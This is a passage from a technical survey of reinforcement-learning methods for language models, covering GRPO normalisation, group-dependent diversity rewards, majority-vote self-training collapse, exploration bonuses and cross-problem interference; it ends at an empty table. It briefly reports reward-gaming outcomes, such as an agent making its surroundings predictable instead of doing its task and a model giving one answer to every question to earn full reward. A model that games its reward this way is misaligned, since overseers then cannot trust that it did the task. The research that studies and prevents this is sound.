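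When every attempt in a group fails, the reward for success is the same for all of them. Most of the remaining variation can then come from the extra reward, and the division cancels its coefficient. Wang varied the coefficient tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1. The largest advantages stayed between about 7 and 9, and in all three runs the agent's success rate ended at 0% or 1%. It had learned to make its surroundings predictable instead of doing the task. (Advantages that large are possible in groups of four attempts because the program normalised over all the steps in a group, up to about 200 values.)

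Removing only the division brought the agent back to the level of one trained without the extra reward, but no higher, so the change prevented harm without making the predictions useful as a reward. Another extra reward didn't cause a collapse because it soon reached its maximum for all attempts, which left no differences for the division to magnify. These experiments come from one researcher and focus on a single kind of signal, but the comparison with and without the division directly tests the cause.

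### The case for keeping the division

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* objects to dividing by the group's standard deviation even when rewards only mark answers right or wrong, because the division gives questions unequal weight. The paper notes that normalising advantages is common in reinforcement learning, but that programs usually compute the standard deviation over a whole batch, so every question has the same divisor. Its headline comparison also removes the division by response length, so the reduction in tokens it reports can't be attributed to dropping the standard deviation.

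Ge and colleagues argue that the unequal weights are useful. Their argument concerns curvature, which measures how quickly the gradient changes as the model's parameters change. Where curvature is high, a long step can overshoot. They prove that, for a simplified policy, the curvature of a prompt's success rate P is at most proportional to P(1 − P). Curvature is therefore low for prompts that the model nearly always or nearly never solves, so training can take longer steps on them, and dividing by the standard deviation lengthens those steps. If updates on different prompts don't interfere, their guarantee for GRPO is better than the one for plain differences whenever the standard deviation, averaged over prompts and training steps, is below 0.4.

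They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on grade-school maths with groups of eight, three times for each method. The final accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Divisor | Easier problems | Harder problems | MATH level 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each group's standard deviation | 97.2 | 87.1 | 58.3 |
| The batch's standard deviation | 96.1 | 85.3 | 55.7 |
| None | 95.1 | 84.2 | 54.1 |

All methods used the learning rate that worked best without a divisor, so the comparison doesn't favour the division. The gap opened in the middle of training, when success rates differed most between prompts. With a 7-billion-parameter model and a harder training set, GRPO finished about 6 points ahead of plain differences on competition problems, but this was a single run. When the model had already solved 68% of the training set, the methods were indistinguishable (85.9% with each group's divisor and 86.1% with none).

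Ge and colleagues give a reason to expect the division to have small effects. In a group of eight with both right and wrong responses, it multiplies the update by between 2 and 3, so it can change the relative weight of two prompts by a factor of at most 1.5. Their optimiser, AdamW, largely cancels any remaining constant factor.

The best method in the last comparison, at 87.1%, kept the division but chose prompts with probability proportional to their standard deviation. This sampling cancels the division, so the method's average update points in the same direction as the plain gradient over all prompts. Its lead is therefore poor evidence for unequal weights, and more likely comes from not using samples on prompts the model has already solved.

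These results conflict less with those of Bereket and Leskovec and of Wang than the titles suggest. Ge and colleagues used right/wrong rewards, where dividing by the standard deviation can only reweight prompts. The failures occurred with graded rewards, where the division can change what training selects. For right/wrong rewards and small groups, there is decent evidence that the division speeds up learning a little and no good evidence that it does serious damage.

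None of this is evidence that removing the division would fix concentration among correct answers. Ge and colleagues' theory assumes that each question has exactly one correct response, and their experiments measure only accuracy, so neither shows how the shares of different correct answers change. D'Aliberti and colleagues did measure these shares and found that the range of solutions narrowed under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO.

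## Rewards that depend on the other responses in the group

In the examples so far, a response's reward has depended only on the response itself. Some training methods deliberately make it depend on the rest of the group too. Diversity rewards give a response more when it differs from the others, while training without labels often rewards a response for agreeing with them. In both cases, a response also affects the other responses' rewards, so subtracting the group's mean reward can change the training objective.

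### Why subtracting the mean is usually harmless

Subtracting a baseline b from a response's reward subtracts b × ∇log π(y) from the update. If b doesn't depend on the response y, this term averages to zero over responses drawn from the policy, so the average update doesn't change. The average is zero because each response contributes b × π(y)∇log π(y) = b × ∇π(y), and the gradients ∇π(y) sum to zero since the probabilities always sum to 1.

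RLOO's baseline is the mean reward of the other responses. When each reward depends only on its own response, this baseline is independent of y because the model drew the other responses separately. *Le Critique* (2026) notes that GRPO's advantages are RLOO's multiplied by (G − 1)/G, so the same conclusion holds for GRPO.

If the other responses' rewards depend on y, so does the baseline, and the proof fails. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, worked out what happens instead. They divide the effect of a response into two parts. Its own value, own(y), is the reward it can expect for itself. Its externality, ext(y), is the total reward its groupmates can expect when y is in the group. If the goal is the highest average reward for the group, the weight on ∇log π(y) should be

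own(y) + ext(y)

GRPO and RLOO subtract a share of the groupmates' rewards, so apart from a constant factor their average update uses

own(y) − ext(y)/(G − 1)

The externality has the wrong sign. A response that raises its groupmates' rewards loses credit for doing so, and one that lowers them gains credit. With ordinary rewards, ext(y) is the same for every response and makes no difference. Gao and colleagues compare GRPO to a tournament because what counts is a response's lead over its groupmates, and these leads sum to zero. (Plain REINFORCE, whose baseline ignores the group, gives the externality a weight of zero.)

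### Two different answers, or one answer twice

Suppose the reward is quality × (1 + 2d), where d is the distance between the two responses in a group of two. The model answers the arithmetic puzzle once with 3 + 6 + 9 and once with 6 × 9 ÷ 3. If both have quality 0.8 and d = 1, both get a reward of 2.4. If the model gives the same answer twice, d = 0 and both get 0.8. The two rewards are equal in each case, so every advantage is zero. The first response's advantage is in general

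½ (q₁ − q₂)(1 + 2d)

where q₁ and q₂ are here the two qualities. Distance only magnifies the difference in quality. Raising the weight of the diversity term therefore makes GRPO favour the better response more strongly, especially in the most diverse pairs.

Larger groups recover part of the bonus. Consider a reward for quality plus λ times the average difference from the groupmates, and write D for a response's expected difference from another response. The response itself gains λD. Each of its G − 1 groupmates gets 1/(G − 1) of its bonus from the comparison with it, so together they also gain λD. The bonus should therefore have weight 2, but under GRPO it has weight 1 − 1/(G − 1). It keeps the fraction

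(G − 2) / [2(G − 1)]

of its proper weight, which is 0 for groups of two, 1/3 for groups of four and 3/7 for groups of eight. The fraction never reaches one half.

Whether this is an error depends on what the designer wants. A designer who wants to reward each response only for its own difference would choose weight 1, which GRPO approaches in large groups. Gao and colleagues reply that nobody wants a negative weight on the externality, and that researchers judge these methods by properties of the whole set of responses.

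For equally good answers, weakening the bonus does less damage than the fractions suggest. In groups of more than two, even the weakened bonus is largest when the policy divides its probability equally among those answers, so training ends at the same equal split as with the full bonus. But the weaker bonus takes longer to overcome the feedback that favours common responses. With independent logits, two equally good methods and λ = 0.1, a bonus at full weight starts to close the gap between the methods once the error rate falls below about 10%, compared with about 3% under GRPO with groups of four.

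### When a larger bonus is enough

The obvious fix is to multiply λ by 2(G − 1)/(G − 2), which is 3 for groups of four and 7/3 for groups of eight. Gao and colleagues prove that this restores the correct average update when a difference between two responses counts equally toward both of their rewards. No multiplier works for groups of two.

It also fails when the bonus multiplies difference by quality, as in DARLING, a published method for training diverse models. A good response then gets a larger bonus than a poor one for the same difference. Part of the reward only moves from one response to the other without changing the total, so it has no effect on the true gradient. It does affect GRPO's gradient, and no choice of λ removes that effect. In exact calculations with graded quality, GRPO with the best λ on a grid reached 11%, 89% and 96% of the optimal group reward for groups of two,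 four and eight. The default λ reached only 70% for groups of eight.

Gao and colleagues' own correction, Team-GRPO, gives each response the advantage

A = G × (mean reward of the group − mean reward of the group without this response)

The second mean is computed as if the response had never been drawn, so it can't depend on the response and is a harmless baseline. The first mean includes the response's effect on the whole group.

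Suppose a group contains three responses that use method a and one that uses method b, all correct. Each response gets 1 for correctness plus the fraction of its groupmates that use the other method. Each a response gets 4/3 and the b response gets 2, so the mean is 1.5. Under GRPO without division by the standard deviation, b's advantage is +0.5 and each a's is −0.17. Without b, every reward would be 1, so Team-GRPO gives b an advantage of 4 × (1.5 − 1) = +2. Without one of the a's, the mean would be 1.67, so each a gets −0.67. Both advantages are four times as large as under GRPO. A factor of 4/3 comes from a longer step, which would apply equally to differences in correctness, and the remaining factor of 3 restores the lost weight of the bonus.

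For rewards built from pairwise comparisons, the correction needs no extra calls to a model. If a judge scores the whole set, the correction needs one more call per response. In groups of two, removing a response leaves nothing to compare, so the method estimates the missing baseline from the remaining response and the rest of the batch. The updates are noisier than RLOO's. In one exact calculation, their variance was 1.7 times as large for groups of four and 5.3 times as large for groups of three.

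### Tests of the tournament theory

Gao and colleagues first trained Qwen3.5-9B to choose among four options with qualities 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, plus a bonus for differing from its groupmates. The model answered with a single letter, so they could read its probabilities directly. They predicted where each method would settle before training it:

| Method | Group size | Predicted probabilities | Trained probabilities |
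| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 2 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| GRPO | 4 | 0.875, 0.125, 0, 0 | 0.878, 0.122, 0, 0 |
| GRPO | 8 | 0.792, 0.208, 0, 0 | 0.797, 0.203, 0, 0 |
| REINFORCE | 4 | 0.750, 0.250, 0, 0 | 0.750, 0.248, 0.002, 0 |
| Team-GRPO | 4 | 0.537, 0.287, 0.138, 0.037 | 0.532, 0.288, 0.136, 0.045 |

In each of the 12 runs with a formula for the end point, the absolute errors in the four probabilities added up to at most 0.018. With groups of four, tripling λ moved GRPO to Team-GRPO's policy, as the theory predicts.

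The second test used GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions with the distribution of people's answers in many countries. The model answered as a randomly chosen adult from a given country, and the average reward was highest when its answers matched the real distribution. The reward includes a penalty for giving the same answer as another response in the group. In a group of two, both responses get the same penalty, so it cancels, and GRPO's update depends only on which answer is more popular among people.

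With two samples per question, the squared error on unseen questions rose from 0.20 to 0.49 under GRPO and fell to 0.08 under Team-GRPO. On 97% of test items, at least 90% of the GRPO model's samples gave the same answer. With four or eight samples per question, GRPO's error was 0.18 and Team-GRPO's was 0.07 to 0.08. At those group sizes, Team-GRPO has the same average update as RLOO with the penalty multiplied by 3 or 7/3, so someone who knew the right multiplier should have done as well with RLOO.

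In the third test, on open-ended prompts from NoveltyBench, the reward multiplied quality by a diversity term, the kind that no multiplier repairs exactly. The researchers drew ten samples per prompt and counted the distinct answers. Utility adds up the quality of the new answers, with later ones counting for less. The figures are averages over three runs:

| Model | Distinct answers | Utility | Quality of one response |
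| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 4.33 | 4.01 | 7.58 |
| GRPO, groups of 2 | 2.65 | 3.44 | 9.04 |
| Team-GRPO, groups of 2 | 4.56 | 4.61 | 8.51 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 3.51 | 4.12 | 9.07 |
| Team-GRPO, groups of 8 | 4.55 | 4.68 | 8.70 |

When asked for a random prime between 1 and 50, the GRPO model trained with groups of two answered 23 in seven of ten samples. The corresponding Team-GRPO model named six different primes. But GRPO's individual responses were better, so someone who needs only one good answer would prefer GRPO.

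The gap narrows with larger groups in this test, but it widens when the reward multiplies correctness by the number of distinct strategies in the group. With that reward, GRPO settled on a single correct strategy, so its final policy earned 67% of Team-GRPO's group reward for groups of two and 44% for groups of eight, according to exact calculations.

### When the commonest answer is the reward

Majority-vote training rewards agreement, the opposite of what the diversity reward does. A model answers an unlabelled question several times, and the training program gives a reward of 1 to responses that agree with the most frequent answer and 0 to the others. Researchers call this test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) because it can run on the very questions the model has to answer. They hope the most frequent answer is usually right.

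Suppose five of eight responses answer x, two answer y and one answers z, and a majority vote gives x a reward of 1 and the others 0. The mean reward is 0.625, so each x gets an advantage of +0.375 and every other response gets −0.625. The next group will probably contain even more x's. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the vote discards every other answer, even if it is correct.

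This feedback is stronger than the feedback between equally good responses. If two answers have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 and a program marks both as correct, nothing pushes their probabilities apart. Under majority voting with very large groups, the first answer's logit rises at a rate of 0.25 and the second's falls at the same rate. GRPO's baseline does not prevent this. If the entire reward is agreement with the other responses in the group, reducing its weight only makes the update step smaller, and Gao and colleagues conclude that the same is true of majority voting.

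Full agreement is an absorbing state, one that training can't leave, because a group with identical rewards produces no update. A softmax policy never fully reaches it, but getting close has almost the same effect. If one answer has probability 0.99, 92% of groups of eight are unanimous. In nearly all the others, the common answer wins the vote and the rare answer gets a negative advantage. A rare correct answer therefore usually becomes less likely when the model samples it, whereas it would become more likely if a checking program assigned the rewards.

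### How early the winner is settled

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding the most likely answer drives its probability to 1. In practice, the rewarded answer is the winner of a vote among a small sample of responses. With eight responses and ties broken at random, an answer with probability 0.55 against a single rival wins only about 61% of votes, so the initial favourite can lose.

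Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, calculated how often this happens. They say that a question has locked into an answer when its probability reaches 0.95. With independent logits, a small step size η and two close leaders, the probability that the runner-up wins is approximately the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds

(initial gap between the two logits) / (σ√η)

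where σ measures the accumulated noise of the votes. Early on, random votes can reverse a small lead. Once the lead is large compared with √η, the feedback enlarges it faster than the noise can undo it. In a simulated question with ten options, groups of eight and a step size of 0.02, the runner-up won 30% of the time. By the same formula, a step a quarter as large would reduce this to about 15%. A smaller step therefore makes the outcome more faithful to the model's initial preference, which helps only if that preference is correct.

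They also trained three language models on multiple-choice questions. Once they accounted for the parameters that different answers share, the predictions they had fixed before training forecast the winners better than a logistic model fitted to the actual outcomes. In the runs that lasted 300 steps, no other answer overtook the winner on any of the 1,792 questions that had locked in.

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for agreement among their own answers or for confidence. Accuracy first rose and then fell with all the rewards they tested. This training strengthens the model's existing preferences, so it helps when confident answers tend to be right. When accuracy fell depended more on the model's starting preferences than on engineering choices. Accuracy did not fall when the dataset was small. *Collective Dynamics of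 Self-Reinforcement* (2026) cites a finding that training was stable with up to 128 problems but consistently went wrong with 512 or more, and attributes this to coupling between problems.

"Collapse" here means a fall in accuracy across many problems. A model trained on a small dataset can avoid such a fall and still settle on a single answer for each problem.

### When exploration prevents collapse

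Exploration here means any term in the reward or loss that keeps the policy spread over several answers. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculated how strong it has to be. In their simplest model, an answer's reward is the probability that another sample agrees with it, and an extra term of strength c pulls the policy toward equal probabilities for all n answers. If one answer has probability M and the others are equal, the two forces balance when

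c = n M(1 − M) / (n − 1)

The right-hand side equals 1/n when all answers are equally likely and reaches its maximum, n/[4(n − 1)], when M is one half. If c is below 1/n, almost every starting policy ends up dominated by one answer. If c is above n/[4(n − 1)], every policy returns to equal probabilities. Between these two values, the result depends on the starting policy.

For ten answers, the boundaries are 0.10 and 0.28. If the leader starts at 0.3 with nine equal rivals, c must be above 0.23 to prevent collapse, so less exploration is needed early on, before the leader has grown. Collapse is harder to prevent with a real majority vote. With groups of 16 and no division by the standard deviation, the boundaries for policies with one leader and equal rivals are 0.36 and 0.77. Raising the sampling temperature changes the speed of collapse but doesn't prevent it.

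A bonus for rare answers can also work. Suppose each response gets an extra −c log(N/G), where N is the number of responses in the group with the same answer. Close to collapse, a typical group that isn't unanimous contains G − 1 copies of the leader and one other answer. The leader earns 1 more from the vote, while the other answer earns c log(G − 1) more from the bonus. The other answer therefore gains ground if

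c > 1/log(G − 1)

which is 0.51 for groups of eight. If the program adds the bonus only after dividing by the standard deviation, c has to be about two to three times larger.

Hwang and Hwang tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 competition-style problems, chosen so that the most common answer was wrong on half of them. They measured collapse on problems where the answers weren't nearly unanimous at the start and the model still usually gave an answer. After 200 steps without the bonus, a single answer made up at least 95% of samples on 66% to 79% of these problems. Adding the bonus before the division, with c = 0.6, reduced that share of problems to at most 2% in all six runs. Adding the same bonus after the division left the share at 62% to 77%.

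Pass@32 was 0.71 with the bonus and 0.56 without it. Pass@1 was lower with the bonus, at 0.37 compared with 0.48 without it and 0.35 before training. The researchers then had a separate model choose the best of 32 answers. Accuracy was 0.57 with the bonus, 0.53 without it, and 0.60 for the untrained model, so neither form of training had produced a better set of candidates.

Exploration also can't correct a wrong majority. Hwang and Hwang prove that, with independent logits, an exploration term that treats all answers alike never changes their order of probability. The term can keep the right answer available, but making that answer the most probable requires information from another source, such as a checking program.

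### Novelty, softer votes and masked answers

*Evolving Language Models without Labels* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses the majority vote to decide which responses are good, and uses novelty only to rank responses within the majority and within the minority. Majority responses get rewards between 0.5 and 1 and minority responses get rewards between −1 and −0.5, so a novel minority response can never beat a majority one. Within each range, rewards are higher for reasoning that is less like the others'. The method, EVOL-RL, also adds an entropy bonus and raises the upper clipping limit so that rare successful responses can gain more before clipping stops them.

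They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME24, a small set of competition problems, and tested it on those and on the following year's (AIME25). Each cell gives pass@1 and pass@16 in per cent:

| Training | AIME24 | AIME25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10.0 / 32.4 | 5.5 / 30.0 |
| Majority voting | 16.7 / 16.7 | 4.6 / 18.5 |
| EVOL-RL | 20.6 / 40.9 | 17.1 / 42.0 |
| EVOL-RL without the novelty reward | 17.7 / 35.6 | 15.9 / 37.4 |
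| EVOL-RL without the entropy bonus | 10.0 / 31.4 | 6.6 / 27.8 |

After training with majority voting, pass@1 and pass@16 are identical on the training problems, so fifteen more attempts solved nothing new. For every problem, the model had settled almost completely on one answer, or at least was almost always right or almost always wrong. EVOL-RL avoided this, but the novelty reward was not the main reason in this experiment, since removing the entropy bonus did far more harm. With a larger training set, MATH-500, the novelty reward mattered more on AIME24. Removing it lowered pass@16 from 43.2 to 27.0, while removing the entropy bonus lowered it to 38.5.

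Another fix replaces the all-or-nothing vote with a reward equal to each answer's frequency. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) analyse it in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Self-Evolution of MLLMs via Continuous Softened Retracing reSampling*, using an idealised replicator-type update. In each round, majority voting multiplies the ratio of a common answer to a rare one by exp(η), where η here is the inverse strength of the KL penalty. The softer reward multiplies it by exp(η(ρ − ε)), where ρ and ε are the two answers' frequencies. With frequencies of 0.6 and 0.1, the log ratio grows half as fast as under majority voting. But as the common answer takes over, ρ − ε approaches 1 and this advantage disappears. Hwang and Hwang's model uses the same kind of reward and also collapses without exploration, so softening the vote alone delays collapse but does not prevent it.

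Yu and colleagues' full method also restarts the model from partway through its own responses, adds noise to the images in the questions, and raises the reward of answers that become more frequent after a restart. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles images and text, they report gains over majority voting of 1.5 to 3.3 points on four benchmarks. These headline figures come from different training sets for different benchmarks. Averaged over the four benchmarks, the gain is 1.4 to 1.9 points, depending on the training set.

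In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead block the update on the final-answer tokens, so their method, OM-GRPO, applies the reward only to the reasoning and formatting. They do this because models in long runs of majority voting gave the same final answer to entire batches of different questions, with accuracy close to zero. Such a model gets a perfect reward whatever the question is. The answer tokens had also moved away from the original model much faster than the reasoning tokens. OM-GRPO also uses answer frequencies as rewards, and refines them by having the model compare pairs of its own solutions.

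OM-GRPO remained stable over ten passes through the data, but removing only the masking made training collapse again. Training also remained stable when the answer tokens received a quarter of the usual update. At half, accuracy slowly declined, and at three quarters it collapsed quickly. On Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy over nine benchmarks was 43.3% with OM-GRPO, 41.4% with majority voting at its best checkpoint, and 43.9% with true answers as the reward.

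Masking removes the shortcut of giving the same answer to every question, but the model's reasoning can still converge on a single answer for each question. When Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B directly on the test problems, its pass@16 on AIME24 fell from 30% to 20% under both majority voting and OM-GRPO.

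## How an update on one problem or token affects others

Training a language model on one question can change its answers to others, which couldn't happen if the logits were independent. For example, training changes how often the model solves benchmark problems, for better or worse, even though those problems normally aren't used in training. All questions share the network's weights, and the network generates every response token by token, so an update that targets one token also changes the probabilities of others.

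### How far an update reaches

Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, start from the effect of a single update. Suppose training on question x samples a response y with advantage A. For a small step size η, the log-probability of a response y′ to another question x′ changes by about

η A × [∇log π(y|x) · ∇log π(y′|x′)]

The bracket is the dot product of two gradients. It is positive when the same change in the weights would make both responses more likely, and negative when a change that makes one more likely makes the other less likely. With independent logits, it is zero for any two different questions.

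The network's last layer gives an idea of when the product is large. This layer turns a hidden vector h, the network's summary of the text so far, into logits. For one token in each response, the layer contributes

(h · h′) × [(e − π) · (e′ − π′)]

where e has a 1 for the sampled token and 0 for every other token, and π lists the next-token probabilities. The first factor is large when the two contexts look alike to the network. The second is usually positive when the two tokens are the same and often negative when they differ. Reinforcing "÷" in one calculation therefore tends to make "÷" more likely in similar calculations, even where division is a mistake.

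*Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* tested this influence on batches from a GRPO run on logic puzzles. When the researchers updated only tokens with a probability below 0.25, the probabilities of tokens above 0.75 changed more than when they updated only those high-probability tokens. The paper attributes this to gradient size, which is roughly proportional to 1 − π, where π is the token's probability, so rare tokens move the shared weights most. Because the researchers chose which tokens to update, this is direct evidence that tokens affect one another, though it doesn't show that the effect favours common solutions.

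### Competition between problems

Nguyen and colleagues use "winner-take-all" to describe competition between problems. They argue that most of the learning signal often comes from problems the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) already solves, and that the resulting updates make correct answers to other problems less likely. They call this second effect negative interference.

To measure interference, they sampled four responses to each training problem from the base model as a fixed probe set. After an update, they computed the average change in the log-probability of the correct responses. A negative average counts as negative interference. They also tracked the average squared change over all the probe responses to measure how strongly updates spread.

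When Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was trained with GRPO for 500 steps on about 40,000 maths problems, its accuracy on four benchmarks rose steadily, but its pass@256 fell below the base model's after about 300 steps. Over the same period, updates on one problem affected other problems more strongly, and the interference measure became more negative. A larger Qwen model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model showed the same pattern.

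The fall in pass@256 shows that training on one set of problems can make correct answers rarer on some other problems. The interference measure is harder to interpret because it depends on both the success rate P and the shares q. Suppose training raises P on a problem from 0.5 to 0.95 while the leading solution's share rises from 0.75 to 0.999. The average log-probability of the base model's correct solutions then falls from −1.26 to −1.78, which would indicate interference even though the model now solves the problem 95% of the time.

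Nguyen and colleagues also compared pairs of checkpoints and found a strong correlation between interference and the change in pass@128. But both quantities gradually fall during training, so checkpoints further apart would tend to show larger falls in both even if neither caused the other.

Problems that the model nearly always solves produce as few updates as those it almost never solves. The model therefore improves faster at first on problems of medium difficulty, but these produce few updates once it has mastered them. Without interference between problems, the model would still improve slowly on the harder ones as long as it occasionally solved them, so interference is needed to explain an actual decline.

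The most concrete case comes from Qwen2.5-Math models, which sometimes write Python code and sometimes reason in ordinary language. Ordinary language was more accurate on the training problems at first, and during training the models stopped using code almost entirely. The preference learned on those problems spread to Minerva, a benchmark of quantitative science questions, where the models also stopped using code even though it had been more accurate. This is an observation from ordinary training runs, since nobody held the use of code fixed to see whether pass@256 on Minerva would recover.

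### Training only on problems the model gets wrong

Nguyen and colleagues' remedy, SELF, skips every problem that the model answers correctly when it always takes the most likely token. It also adds a forward KL penalty, with the base model as the reference. The table gives pass@1 and pass@256 on Minerva in per cent:

| Model | Base | GRPO | SELF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16.8 / 70.7 | 24.0 / 65.1 | 23.1 / 68.8 |
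| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 11.6 / 66.9 | 29.4 / 60.7 | 30.4 / 71.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 8.3 / 49.3 | 15.8 / 50.7 | 17.0 / 57.4 |

Across three models and four benchmarks, SELF beat GRPO in all 12 comparisons at the largest number of samples, and it beat the base model in nine. Its pass@1 stayed within about two points of GRPO's. Training time was also similar, because skipping problems saved enough time to offset generating the extra response needed to filter them.

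These results are good evidence that the combination works, but they don't show why. The researchers report no run with only the filter or only the penalty. The filter also has two effects: it stops easy problems from influencing others, and it stops training from making the solutions to the easy problems less varied.

Clipping can't do the same, because it acts only on tokens in the current batch. In Nguyen and colleagues' runs, violations of the clipping range for probability ratios stayed stable on the training batch but kept growing on the probe set.

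### Semantic coupling

*When Sharpening Becomes Collapse* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two causes of narrowing. Sampling bias affects the question being trained, because training on a small group of sampled answers reinforces the solutions that group happens to contain. Semantic coupling spreads that reinforcement to related questions through the shared weights. The model can therefore lose a valid method for a question it never trained on.

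Over-sharpening occurs when the probability of at least one correct solution falls below its value in the reference model. This condition is stricter than a loss of share. If a solution's probability rises from 0.125 to 0.141 while its rival gains more, the solution loses share, but over-sharpening has not reduced its probability.

To analyse coupling, they assume that the update gives each sampled response its intended logit change with the smallest possible change in the weights. They then compare two responses to a related question, one that resembles a response in the group and one that doesn't. In the simplest case, the smallest push that the first can receive, divided by the largest that the second can receive, is

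R = s (λ/ρ + G − 1) − 1

Here s is the fraction of the group's total reinforcement that goes to the first response, adjusted for repeated copies. λ is the squared length of a response's gradient, and ρ is the dot product of the gradients of two different responses. When R is large, the familiar response gains far more than the other, and rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 can then make the other less likely.

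The derivation assumes that moving to the related question shrinks every dot product by the same factor. That factor cancels out of R, so in this model coupling transfers the same sampling bias to the related question, but more weakly. The model also assumes that the pushes in a group never oppose each other, which excludes cases where penalising a wrong response makes a similar correct one less likely.

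Fan and colleagues illustrated the idea with a tiny classifier that takes four numbers describing a cat and chooses among the labels Cat, Dog, Persian and Siamese. They trained it only on Persian cats and rewarded both Cat and Persian. In every setting, the classifier ended up on one of these two labels, and which one was a matter of chance. Larger groups delayed this outcome but didn't prevent it.

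Meanwhile, the classifier became worse at recognising Siamese cats, which it never saw in training. It worsened faster when the description of a Siamese was more like that of a Persian. If the classifier has a single layer of weights, the transfer is easy to calculate. A logit change on the Persian input produces a change 72% as large on the Siamese input in the most similar setting and 58% as large in the least similar.

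The experiment isolates transfer because the researchers varied only the similarity. But the label Siamese earned no reward on Persian inputs, so training directly suppressed it there. The result shows a penalty spreading to an input where it doesn't belong, but the experiment doesn't test how two equally correct answers compete.

It doesn't confirm the formula for R either. The main text says that λ/ρ rises with similarity, but in the appendix's calculations it falls, from 1.72 in the least similar setting to 1.38 in the most similar. With the appendix's values, R would be smallest in the setting where the damage was fastest.

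Fan and colleagues propose two countermeasures. Inverse-success advantage calibration (IAC) multiplies the advantage of each correct response by the number of wrong responses in its group. In a group of eight, a lone correct response gets a factor of 7, while each of seven correct responses gets a factor of 1. The second method trains a memory network on past samples and subtracts part of its logits from the model's when sampling new responses, so responses that have appeared often become less likely to appear again. In the cat example, IAC alone slowed the collapse, and the two methods together stopped it.

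Most of the language-model experiments used IAC alone, because the memory network made sampling take about five times as much compute. Compared with GRPO, IAC raised average pass@8 over six maths benchmarks from 70.4% to 72.3% for Qwen3-4B, from 71.3% to 73.8% for Qwen3-8B, and from 76.4% to 78.8% for Qwen3-14B. Average accuracy also rose by about 1.5 points. These results come from each method's best checkpoints, so they don't show what happens late in training.

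IAC gives all correct responses in a group the same factor, so it can't favour the rarer method within that group. Any benefit to the methods' shares must come from giving easy questions less influence. Discarding the easiest quarter of the questions helped less than IAC did. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B reached a pass@8 of 92.1% with discarding, 94.5% with IAC and 91.4% with GRPO. This supports reweighting questions, but neither experiment measured how much training on one question affected another.

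### Entropy and covariance

At the level of single tokens, researchers often follow entropy. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derived a law for how it changes. If an update changes the logits by small amounts Δz, entropy H changes by

ΔH ≈ −Cov(log π, Δz)

The covariance weights each option by its probability. It is positive when the options that gain most are already likely, and entropy then falls. Under ordinary gradient ascent with independent logits, Δz equals ηπa, where a is the option's advantage, so

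ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log π, πa)

For the natural gradient, a replaces πa.

The first formula holds for any small change in the logits of a softmax, whatever caused it. The second holds only if every token after every possible opening has its own logit, the update follows the exact gradient, and a is the true advantage of choosing that token at that point. GRPO instead gives all tokens in a response the same noisy advantage. When applied to whole responses, the law also leaves out changes in how often the model reaches each opening.

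Even when all these conditions hold, the law describes the entropy of the whole distribution and not the shares of correct solutions. The two can move in opposite directions. With probabilities of 0.375 for method a, 0.125 for method b and 0.5 for a single wrong answer, the ordinary gradient raises entropy at a rate of 0.044, although method a is gaining on method b. With probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the natural gradient lowers entropy at a rate of 0.15 while the ratio of a to b stays exactly the same. Falling entropy is therefore weak evidence that one correct solution is displacing another. (Some clipping methods use the covariance to choose which tokens to hold back.)

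### Importance ratios and ReCo

*ReCo* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop in GRPO's token update, in which tokens that have gained probability gain more. GRPO multiplies each token's gradient by its importance ratio, p/p_old. If a token's probability has risen from p_old = 0.60 to p = 0.66, the ratio is 1.1, so its next gradient is 10% larger.

When a rewarded token becomes more likely, the ratio of its new probability to its old one (p/p_old) rises, which strengthens its next update. This loop is limited because fresh samples reset the ratio to 1 and clipping limits its drift. The ratio also strengthens the penalty on a wrong token that has become more likely. Training uses the ratio to correct for old samples. The old policy draws a token with probability p_old, so multiplying by p/p_old gives the token an average weight of p, as fresh sampling would. Common responses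 therefore get only the advantage they would have under fresh sampling.

In Park and colleagues' runs, each batch of 256 questions was split into four updates of 64 questions each, and the program used every response only once. A token's ratio could therefore differ from 1 only because earlier updates on other questions had already changed that token's probability, so even this loop depends on shared weights. The loop can't be necessary for narrowing, because d'Aliberti and colleagues found narrowing in runs where the ratio was always 1.

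ReCo changes the update at two levels:

- For whole responses, it divides the update by G times the response's average token probability (a geometric mean), so likely responses count for less.
- For tokens, it replaces the importance ratio with p(1 − p) / [p_old(1 − p_old)]. When a token rises from 0.60 to 0.70, GRPO's ratio is 1.17 but ReCo's is 0.875.

The quantity p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, and Park and colleagues say that the new ratio gives more weight to choices that are still uncertain. But the ratio compares each token only with its own earlier state, so a token with probability 0.99 and one with probability 0.5 both have a ratio of 1 if their probabilities have not changed.

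The response weight is also a rough substitute for the true probability. If two 200-token responses have average token probabilities of 0.90 and 0.85, the first is about 92,000 times as likely as the second, but its weight is only 6% smaller. ReCo therefore doesn't come close to cancelling the factor π behind the feedback between equally good responses. It uses the average because raw probabilities would give long responses enormous weights.

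Average pass@64 over five maths benchmarks was as follows, in per cent:

| Model | Base | GRPO | ReCo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
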